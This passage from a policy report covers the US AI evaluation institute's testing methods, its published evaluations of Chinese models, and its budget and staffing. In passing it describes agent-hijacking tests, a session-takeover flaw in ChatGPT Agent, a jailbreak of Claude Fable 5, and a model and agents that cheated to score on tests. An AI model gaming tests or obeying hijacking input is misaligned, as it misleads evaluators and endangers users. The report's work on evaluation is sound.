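The testers then choose which risks to look for. They get help from the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute chairs and which includes experts from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy and Homeland Security departments. Security clearances matter most at this stage, because someone who knows which step in making a nerve agent amateurs usually fail at may be able to tell the testers what to ask only in a classified setting. For GLM-5.2, the institute tested general ability, hacking, how easily an outsider could hijack the model when it worked as an agent, and whether it refused dangerous requests about hacking and biology.

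Building the tests probably takes the most skilled labor, so the institute borrows what it can. One of its hacking tests, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. The institute made another test from 285 hard puzzles on an Arizona State University platform. To study hijacking, it built a copy of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also wrote PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language, and has kept that test private. A high score on a public test means little if the model saw the test during training, which may have happened.

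Running the tests takes computing power and attention to detail. In the puzzle test, each model could use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per puzzle, or up to 285 million in all, with input counted at a discount. Z.ai supplies a special prompt for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. The testers checked their setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. They also have to watch for cheating, because agents sometimes find ways to score points without doing the task.

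The token limit affects the results. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models kept getting further through a simulated attack on a company network as the testers allowed them more tokens, up to 100 million. A low limit is fair for ranking models, but it understates what a patient, well-funded attacker could do with them.

To compare a new model with earlier ones, the institute uses item response theory, a method developed for human exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The institute finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models and converts them to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. In its May 2026 evaluation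 of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put that model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

When the institute tests an American model, its most important report is often the one it gives the company, which can fix what the testers found. In 2025 the institute found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a hijacking attack, they let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Other agencies get results through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees only what officials choose to release. The institute finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model, and published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). By November the institute had stopped publishing its research, according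 to ABC News.

### The published evaluations

Since 2025, most of the institute's public evaluations have been of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring). It reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The biggest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, and the Chinese models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

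That December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the best Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, both models scored 40%, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers to political questions agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

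An American agency that ranks American models first invites suspicion, especially when the President has directed it, in his action plan, to look for Chinese propaganda. Its later evaluations are fairly reassuring. The institute found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and its attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 with publicly known attacks all failed. It also committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results on them.

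The institute's fastest evaluation was of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it tested with its British counterpart. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out seven days after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on about 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. In a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so that result applies to small, poorly protected systems.

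| Model | Results published | Time since release | Tests of ability | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | About six weeks for V3.1, the newest | 19 benchmarks in all, including security and censorship | Behind American models on nearly all |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | 8 benchmarks | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks |
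| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Tested in April | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | 9 benchmarks | About 6 months behind overall, 4 on hacking |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | 1 benchmark and 1 simulated network | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well below the best American models |

The institute evaluated Kimi K3 quickly partly because it did less testing. The model's hosting allowed only a selection of hacking tests, and the estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark also differs between the two July publications, at 21.4% in one and 24% in the other. The 2.6-point difference is larger than the stated error of 0.9 points, but small compared with the 57% that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored.

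Keeping the tests hard enough may be a bigger problem than running them. The institute used eight benchmarks on Kimi K2 Thinking. When it reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro less than five months later, it had dropped four of them, including both hacking tests. Two of the four it kept are mathematics tests on which GLM-5.2 and the leading American models all now score 95% or more, so these tests no longer separate the models. The old results still help to place models on the common scale, but the turnover casts doubt on the Institute for Progress's assumption that most tests will run for years without major changes.

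The published tests also leave gaps. The biology test in the GLM-5.2 report measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. More generally, CAISI has admitted that many AI evaluations don't specify precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* put draft guidelines on the subject out for comment.

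### What is known about tests of American models

The institute's last public reports devoted to new American models date from late 2024, when it and the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but it has continued to test such models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, or roughly two a month since it signed the first agreements in August 2024. Some were of leading models that the companies had not released. The figure is hard to interpret because an "evaluation" could be a full assessment or a check of a single safeguard.

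The institute's reports on Chinese models include some results for American models for comparison. For the GLM-5.2 report, the institute ran Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards, such as filters on what users ask, switched off. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 41% and Opus 4.8 38%. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview, scoring 71% to its 66%. So the institute had special access to the models that alarmed Washington that spring. The scores don't show whether it got access before the companies released the models, or whether anyone acted on what it found.

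The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June gives a better idea of the institute's speed. When the government restricted the model on 12 June, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details, and that the jailbreak it believed was responsible had turned up only minor, already known flaws. The company then added a filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the model's return on 1 July. According to Anthropic, the institute had by then tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The institute's own report is not public, and Anthropic had good reason to quote it favorably. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the institute tested quickly enough to be useful, and thought well even of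 the old safeguards, which the government had found inadequate.

Intelligence agencies, rather than the institute, tested Mythos on their own classified networks in 2026. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model found weaknesses within hours. Senator Mark Warner went further, saying the head of the NSA had told him that it "broke into" almost all of the networks. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it, and that the official did not say Mythos had exploited any.

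The June 2026 executive order also put other agencies in charge of classified hacking tests. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) lists the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Pentagon) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as responsible for designing them. NIST helps, according to another law firm, Pillsbury, but the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough for the order to cover.

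### Releases compared with reports

Between February and early July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least eight major models (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5). The institute published no report devoted to any of them. Chinese companies had released at least five by mid-August (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), and NIST's list of the institute's publications has entries on all but Kimi K2.6. The public record therefore covers nearly all the leading Chinese models but almost no American ones. This looks like a choice about what to publish, since Chinese companies can't object and American ones share their models in confidence. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the extra money in the FY2027 budget request would pay for more analysis of Chinese models, among other things.

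A report like the one on GLM-5.2 takes about three weeks, so eight done one after another would take about 24 weeks, slightly longer than the period in which the eight American models appeared. Testing models from Google, xAI and the Chinese companies would take more time. The institute can work on several reports at once, and repeat tests should be quicker. But such a small office would have little spare capacity if two companies released models in the same week or one of the tests needed rebuilding.

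How quickly the institute needs to test a model depends on how the results will be used. The June order asks companies to provide new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A 22-day assessment fits within that period, but leaves only about a week for the company to fix a problem and the testers to check the fix.

There is more time to prepare for open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent ones 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. So a new hacking skill in a closed American model is a warning that anyone may be able to download something similar within about half a year. The warning can be short. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, released in August, for two weeks because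 the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Three weeks of testing is quick enough to give that kind of warning, provided the results reach the people who have to patch the software.

Outsiders cannot tell from the record how thorough the 40 or more evaluations were, how many releases the institute missed, or how often a company changed a model because of a result. The British institute is more open. It included the number of attempts and the token limits when it published its test of Mythos Preview, so outsiders can at least see how much work went into the test.

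### DualChem, a test from an outside partner

The institute can get more done by having someone else build the tests. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluation tools, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale had the capacity to build the test.

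DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. They are realistic questions whose answers could help a drug developer or a poisoner. Models find them harder to handle than the openly harmful questions that made up most of earlier chemistry tests, because refusing would often be a mistake.

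Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. On average, they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was differed a good deal from the experts'. The models usually answered questions they had classified as possibly dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

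This is useful evidence about safeguards but weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are, because a correct written answer doesn't show that a beginner could use it in a laboratory. Testing that requires experiments with people. The questions are new and private, though, so models can't have learned the answers in training.

The institute's partnership with Scale began in February 2025, so its first benchmark took 20 months to appear, during which developers released several generations of models. The next one could come sooner because the two now have an established process. Scale says it could repeat that process in any field the government cares about, though it would also profit from doing so. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Scale can reasonably write questions, but the institute should probably run the tests itself when the results affect one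 of Meta's competitors.

### What government testing adds

Developers test their own models, and private firms test them too. The developers see a model months before anyone else, know how they trained it and have far more computing power than the institute. If their tests were enough, federal testing would mostly repeat them.

The institute's evaluations of Chinese models suggest that company tests are not always enough. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but the institute rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. American developers publish much more on these subjects, but they still choose the tests and decide what counts as passing.

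However, a private tester could have caught the same discrepancy. V4 Pro did much worse than the leading American models on PortBench, the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private group, owns ARC-AGI-2 and keeps the version used here out of general circulation. The discrepancy showed up because DeepSeek had not picked the tests, and the foundation can supply such tests as well as a government can.

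Private testers already work on the same risks. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The institute has research agreements with outside evaluators, including METR, RAND and SecureBio. Private groups may also cover more subjects. Two days before the government restricted Fable 5, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The institute's recent public evaluations cover hacking and, to some extent, biology, but not the other two areas.

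The best reply is OpenAI's point that the government has classified knowledge of weapons and cyber threats, which is a good reason for some part of the government to test models. No private firm could have run Mythos against classified networks, for instance.

The case for having the institute do this testing is less obvious. NIST gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations, while the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies hold most of the secrets. Any competent firm could run its published hacking tests, which use publicly known flaws and university puzzles. The institute's advantage is that it can connect developers, who already give it their models, with the security agencies, which already send it experts. The June order weakens that advantage for hacking, where the NSA now has its own process. For chemical and biological weapons, which the order's classified tests don't cover,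 the institute would be harder to replace.

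## What the institute's work costs and what Congress has offered

Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for FY2026. For FY2027, the administration has asked for either $27 million or $28 million (NIST documents differ), and a House committee has offered up to $15 million. All these sums are far below the $84 million that the Institute for Progress estimates the full list of tasks would cost. FY2027 began without a regular budget, and the stopgap law that now funds NIST runs out on 11 December 2026.

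### Requests and results since FY2025

The Biden administration made the first large request in March 2024, asking for about $48 million more for AI at NIST in FY2025. Some of it was for the institute, which had just received up to $10 million in its first appropriation. Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution for FY2025 instead of a regular budget, and the increase was lost. NIST's laboratory research got $857.2 million, the same as the year before, according to the March 2026 budget update by Gates and Szakal.

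For FY2026 the Trump administration proposed to cut NIST by more than a quarter, and Congress refused. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement that came with the final law, which set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for AI at NIST. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" was for the institute. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the institute less and still followed the instruction.

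The table separates requests, committee proposals and final laws. Sums are in millions of dollars, and a dash means the budget summaries give no separate figure. Except in the Senate row, the last column leaves out directed projects, which are one-time items that members of Congress pick.

| Year and stage | The institute | All AI work at NIST | NIST as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 request | Part of the AI increase | About 48 more | — |
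| FY2025 enacted | — | 51.0 | 1,157.0 |
| FY2026 request | — | — | 831.9 |
| FY2026 enacted | Up to 10 | At least 55 | 1,183.9 |
| FY2027 request | 27 or 28 | 73.0 | 854.0 |
| FY2027 House committee | Up to 15 | — | 1,025.2 |
| FY2027 Senate committee | — | — | About 1,100, perhaps with directed projects |

### Why the starting figure varies

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the institute's existing budget at $11 million, $1 million more than the maximum Congress set, and does not explain the difference. At least two explanations fit the numbers. NIST counts $56 million for all its AI work in FY2026, also $1 million above Congress's figure, so it may have found an extra $1 million and given it to the institute. Or the $11 million may already include the $0.947 million that NIST added to its AI program for inflation.

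The inflation adjustment probably also explains why the request has two totals. The submission adds a program increase of $16.053 million to the $11 million, for a total of $27 million. In June, Gates and Szakal instead showed the institute going from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. That $17 million rise is the whole increase for AI, including inflation. The $1 million difference is trivial for NIST but is about a tenth of the institute's budget.

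The Institute for Progress gives a third figure for FY2026, an estimate of roughly $15 million, one-third of it from a loan. The loan probably came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs to help agencies pay for computer projects and which agencies often have to repay. OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, a public copy of a spending approval from the White House budget office, lists $5.2 million from that fund in NIST's research account for FY2026. If this is the loan, the AI Safety Institute's usable money would rise by about $12 million under the FY2027 request, not $16 million or $17 million, because part of the increase would replace money that is running out.

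### What the increase would buy

NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

The NIST submission also lists the 34 jobs the money would create, from AI research scientists to two specialists in offensive hacking. Most carry a salary of either $143,913 or $169,279. Pay and benefits come to $5.1 million in the first year, or 32% of the increase. Research contracts take another $3.0 million, other outside services $2.1 million, and equipment $1.8 million. The submission has no separate line for computing, so it is hard to tell how many models the institute could afford to run, or for how long.

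The first-year figure for pay is low because NIST assumes the new jobs will be vacant for a quarter of the year. Employing all 34 people for a full year would cost about $6.8 million in pay and benefits. The institute would then need another $1.7 million in its second year, either from a larger budget or by spending less on contracts and equipment.

NIST expects to publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in FY2027 with the increase and four without it. By FY2029 the numbers are twelve and five. The same staff would also do confidential tests for companies and other agencies, which make up much of the institute's work. Dividing the $16 million by the four additional reports in FY2027, which gives $4 million each, therefore overstates what a report costs.

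The target of eight reports a year is nevertheless the only measure of output that NIST attached to this request. Eight reports would fall well short of the number of major releases, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least that many models in about five months of 2026. And if the halt in publishing that ABC News reported in November continues, the institute will miss its target however much money Congress provides. To judge whether the money had done any good, a committee would also need to count the institute's confidential work.

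### Growing inside a shrinking agency

The institute's increase is the only program increase in NIST's request. Excluding directed projects, NIST's total funding would fall 28%, from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million.

The laboratories would lose a smaller percentage than that. More than half of the $330 million cut comes from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, the advice network for small manufacturers, and another $40 million from building maintenance and repairs. Laboratory research would lose about $115 million, or 14%, which is still a serious cut. Compared with what NIST would need to keep pace with inflation, biotechnology would lose 35% and quantum science 32%, but cybersecurity and privacy only 5%.

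The institute could grow under this budget, at least for a while. Its $16 million is only about a ninth of what NIST wants to take from other research programs. It tests software, often on rented servers, and doesn't need NIST's neutron source or fire laboratory. The cut to cybersecurity is too small to do much harm to its work on hacking. Losing biotechnology staff might hurt its work more, since they are obvious people to consult about a biology test.

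The plan for the other laboratories is less believable, because on paper it cuts research budgets without cutting any jobs. NIST's largest research program, on the basic science of measurement, would keep its 829 full-time workers while its budget fell from $257 million to $204 million. Workers in NIST's emerging-technology programs, which include AI, cost an average of about $238,000 each in pay and benefits. If the 829 measurement workers cost the same, their pay and benefits would total $197 million, leaving about $7 million for instruments, supplies and contracts. NIST could hardly run a measurement program on that. Either many of these workers would leave, or the administration expects Congress to reject the cut again.

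Cuts on this scale matter to the institute because it relies on the rest of NIST for more than scientific advice. NIST's personnel office has to process the institute's 34 new hires, and its purchasing office has to buy the computing. The institute also benefits from NIST's reputation for careful measurement, and a few years of such cuts could do lasting damage to that reputation.

### The House and Senate proposals for FY2027

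The House Appropriations Committee's report on the FY2027 bill (2026) provides up to $15 million for the institute, compared with $10 million in FY2026. NIST must use part of the money for a new grant program on security features for AI chips, including ways to verify a chip's location, which could help to catch smugglers. The committee doesn't say how large the grants should be. If they took $5 million of the $15 million, the institute would have the same amount for everything else as it did in FY2026.

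The committee also gives NIST other AI work without setting aside money for it. Within 180 days of the law's enactment, NIST would have to produce a voluntary framework for the security of AI systems and publish guidance on the risks of open-source models. The institute would probably do some of this, since the committee names it when explaining the framework. Its staff might therefore have less time for testing.

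The House bill provides $725 million for NIST's laboratory research outside community projects, $4 million less than the President requested, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The committee would restore the manufacturing partnership in full and spend $275 million on research projects chosen by members of Congress, about 18 times the most it would give the institute. It would also keep quantum science at no less than its FY2026 level of $90 million, while the President asked for $62 million. Protecting quantum science within a slightly smaller total leaves less for everything else, and the institute's increase is one of the few new items that could be cut.

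The Senate's bill came much later, as a committee draft dated 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republicans, gives NIST $1.1 billion and lists AI among the fields the money should support, but has no figure for the institute. It also doesn't specify whether the $1.1 billion includes directed projects, so the amount can't be compared directly with the House total.

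The Senate bills keep most civilian research accounts close to their FY2026 levels, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. This is good news for most of NIST but less helpful to an office that needs two or three times its current budget. Appropriators can still easily raise funding for one small program within a flat total, and an extra $17 million would be about 1.5% of the Senate's figure for NIST.

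### What a stopgap costs

The current continuing resolution runs from 1 October to 11 December. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, negotiators had still not settled the final sums by mid-November.

At a rate of $10 million a year, the institute receives about $2.0 million over those 72 days. That is about $3.5 million less than it would have received at the requested $28 million a year, but only $1 million less than at the House's $15 million. The shortfall grows with every extension. If Congress took until 23 January, as it did for FY2026, the shortfall against the request would reach $5.7 million. A full-year stopgap, like the one for FY2025, would raise it to $18 million.

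Most of this is a delay rather than a permanent loss. If Congress later passes the full $28 million, the institute will get all of it, and NIST's research money doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year. But the institute can't responsibly offer someone a permanent job with money that may never come. The request is based on the average new employee starting three months into the fiscal year, at the end of December. With no final law in early December and a federal hiring process still to follow, the institute will almost certainly miss that date.

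Trump signed the FY2026 law on 23 January 2026, but the budget office's approval of NIST's research spending for the year is dated 10 April (OMB, 2026). Agencies can usually spend at an interim rate in the meantime, so the laboratories still had money. Planning a new testing program is still difficult when the schedule for spending the money isn't final until more than half the fiscal year has passed.

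The FY2026 agreement makes it hard for NIST to move money to the institute from elsewhere without waiting for Congress. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies need prior approval from the appropriations committees to cut a program listed in the explanatory statement or shift its money. The rule gives the institute some protection from a hostile Secretary, but it also limits how quickly a Secretary who supports the institute could expand it.

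Appropriators who are reluctant to give more can reasonably argue that Congress shouldn't add money to a program that can't spend what it has. For FY2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million, leaving a quarter unused. It planned to catch up in FY2026 by committing $70.0 million, well above that year's appropriation.

Some of the money may have gone unspent because Congress settled the FY2025 budget almost halfway through the year and the new administration had frozen most federal hiring. The figures also cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show how much of the unspent money was the institute's. But they suggest that a sudden jump to $100 million would leave large unspent balances at first, so it would be sensible to raise the budget over two or three years.

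### How many people the money would pay for

To illustrate what the competing sums mean, suppose that the institute spends 60% of its budget on staff and that each person costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office costs. Every million dollars in the budget would then pay for two people.

On these assumptions, $10 million pays for 20 people and $28 million for 56. The other rows of the table each change one assumption, except the last, which uses the pay and staff share in NIST's plan for the FY2027 increase.

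| Assumption | $10M | $15M | $20M | $28M | $100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on staff, $300,000 each | 20 | 30 | 40 | 56 | 200 |
| 60% on staff, $200,000 each | 30 | 45 | 60 | 84 | 300 |
| 60% on staff, $500,000 each | 12 | 18 | 24 | 34 | 120 |
| 30% on staff, $300,000 each | 10 | 15 | 20 | 28 | 100 |
| 32% on staff, $203,000 each | 16 | 23 | 31 | 44 | 156 |

NIST's plan differs from the example in two ways that largely offset each other. Each employee costs less, at about $203,000 for a full year with benefits, but a much smaller share of the money, 32%, goes to staff. As a result, $28 million pays for 44 people, compared with 56 in the example. The 32% share applies only to the increase, and the institute may well spend a larger part of its existing budget on staff.

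The number of people the institute can employ depends as much on the share of its budget spent on staff as on pay. If longer tests and more capable models drive up the computing bill until staff get only 30% of the budget, the institute loses half its people even if salaries don't change. At $500,000 per person, which may be closer to what some of these specialists could earn at a leading developer, the full $28 million request would support only 34 people.

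A budget of $10 million looks too small for the institute's current mission under every assumption in the table. Even under the most favorable one, it would pay for only 30 people to do all six of the mission's tasks. A budget of $100 million would pay for at least 100 people under any of the assumptions, but the institute probably could not find that many quickly.

### The authorization bills

The bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

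That $20 million a year would be twice what Congress gave the institute in FY2026, but less than the administration wants for FY2027. It would also stay flat for six years, so with inflation at 3%, it would buy in FY2032 about what $17 million buys in FY2027. It would be odd for Congress to pass a law to strengthen the institute that sets a lower figure than the one proposed by a President who wants to cut NIST by 28%.

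The committee knew that $20 million was too low. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the institute could hire under special rules. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he also supported a higher sum but didn't want it to "undermine future progress on the bill". $20 million looks like the sum the committee thought it could pass easily, and no one at the meeting seems to have defended it as an estimate of what the work costs.

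The $100 million figure also appears in a much larger proposal. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, covers both the institute and rules for frontier developers. Roll Call reported that it would also override many state AI laws. This makes the larger sum harder to get, because a member who wants a $100 million institute but objects to overriding state laws would have to accept both or vote against both. The committee's bill lets that member support the institute on its own.

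| Proposal | Sum for the institute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million a year, FY2027 to FY2032 | Approved by the committee in June 2026 |
| Obernolte amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | $100 million | Discussion draft, part of a wider AI package |

No bill to authorize the institute has become law. This Congress ends at the start of January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it and the new committee would have to vote on it again. A small bill with unanimous support can sometimes pass in December as part of a larger bill. The defense authorization is the usual choice because Congress passes one every year.

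Even if the committee's bill became law, appropriators could ignore its figure. The House Appropriations Committee had already proposed a maximum of $15 million for FY2027 when the Science Committee settled on $20 million. Federal science programs often receive less than their authorized sums for years. A high authorization helps supporters because they can point to the gap each spring, but it provides no money for evaluations.

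### The comparison with Britain

Supporters of a bigger budget often point to the UK AI Security Institute, which puts its funding at £66 million a year, or close to $90 million. That agrees with Transformer's statement that the British institute has almost six times as much money as the American one, if the American total includes the loan. It is also close to the Institute for Progress's figure of $84 million.

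The two budgets don't cover the same things, however. The British institute spends some of its money on outside researchers instead of its own testers, including for work on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the United States, other agencies, such as the NSA and the Energy Department, do much of the work related to national security. Including their spending on AI testing would make the American total larger, perhaps by a lot, but no public figure for that total exists.

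Computing distorts the comparison in the other direction. The British institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it doesn't pay for out of its £66 million. The American institute has to rent servers or borrow computing time from other agencies. Technical salaries are also generally lower in London than in San Francisco, where some of the American institute's staff work.

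By Transformer's ratios, the British institute has almost six times as much money as the American one and more than three times as many staff, which gives it a little under twice as much money per person. British staff are probably no more expensive, so most of the extra money per person must go to grants, contracts and computing. Comparing the testing teams alone would be fairer and, at a rough estimate, would give a ratio closer to three than to six. Britain would still be well ahead, though its economy is much smaller and its only leading developer, London-based Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

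### Has anyone worked out what the tasks cost?

When Obernolte withdrew his amendment, he conceded that nobody could yet put an exact figure on what the institute needs, Roll Call reported. He expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for a full House vote. An appropriator could fairly ask why Congress should increase the institute's budget tenfold when its main supporter can't say what the work costs.

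Obernolte is right about the exact sum, but Congress has more information than his remark suggests. The Institute for Progress, the Cato Institute analysis and NIST's FY2027 submission all give figures for the cost of the work.

The estimates for a basic service are the more convincing ones. The Institute for Progress started from a list of tasks and reached $26 million, while NIST added 34 jobs to its existing office and reached $27 million. The methods are different enough that the agreement gives both estimates some support, even if the administration's priorities influenced both. The House committee's $15 million is well below either estimate, and the shortfall grows once NIST has paid for the chip grants.

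The case for $84 million or $100 million is weaker. The larger estimate from the Institute for Progress assumes that most tests will last for many years. That is doubtful, because the AI Safety Institute's benchmarks turn over quickly. Constantly rebuilding tests would raise the cost, but partners such as Scale AI could build some of them, and AI might make them cheaper to write. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger without knowing how much labor and computing a typical evaluation takes.

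The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it must have at least rough figures for what they cost. Congress could ask for those figures without a new law. Federal Budget IQ reported that the FY2026 agreement required every agency in the bill to send the appropriators a spending plan within 45 days. The next agreement could tell NIST to include the average cost of an evaluation and of keeping a test up to date. If some figures would reveal too much about a company's model, NIST could send them to the committees in confidence.

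## How many experts the institute needs and whether it can hire them

The institute probably has between 20 and 50 people. NIST does not publish a headcount for it, and its budget tables give only a total for all NIST's AI jobs, which was 81 in FY2025 and 93 in FY2026, with 127 requested for FY2027. The lower estimate comes from the institute's $10 million budget, which would pay for about 20 employees if 60% of it went on staff at $300,000 each. The upper estimate allows for people paid from outside that budget, and roughly fits what is known about the institute's British counterpart. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised a technical staff of more than 100, and Transformer put its total staff at more than three times that of the American institute.

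Counting only the employees on NIST's payroll can leave out many of the people who work in an office like this. Some are detailees, who are on loan from other agencies and keep their old jobs. Others are fellows and guest researchers, usually paid by a university or nonprofit, or contractors, who work for a company that NIST pays. In January 2025 NIST as a whole had 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. The institute probably relies less on visitors, because it handles companies' secrets, but NIST has not published a breakdown.

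### A freeze, then layoffs

The institute started small. In May 2024 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House hearing that NIST was spending $6 million on it, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). Congress had just cut NIST's budget, and Locascio said the agency had been forced to "stop hiring and filling gaps". NIST also took on fewer students and postdocs, according to Taylor's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024). The institute did a little better than the rest of NIST, since it had added five people to its leadership team the month before.

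Fortune (2025) reported that both Locascio and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left by February 2025. That month Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all NIST employees still on probation expected to lose their jobs, and that the cuts would gut the institute. New federal employees usually spend at least a year on probation, so an office barely a year old was especially exposed. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) warned that the layoffs would weaken the government's AI expertise and probably delay Trump's own AI goals.

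The layoffs turned out to be much smaller. In early March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that run its semiconductor programs, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). The institute's testers therefore kept their jobs, though some may have started looking for more secure jobs elsewhere.

NIST lost many more people through resignations and early retirement than through firings. NIST's Christopher Szakal reported that by May 2025 the agency had about 420 fewer employees than in January, a drop of roughly 12% from 3,400. The 73 firings account for about a sixth of that drop. Most of the others accepted offers to resign and stay on the payroll for some months, to retire early, or to leave for a payment.

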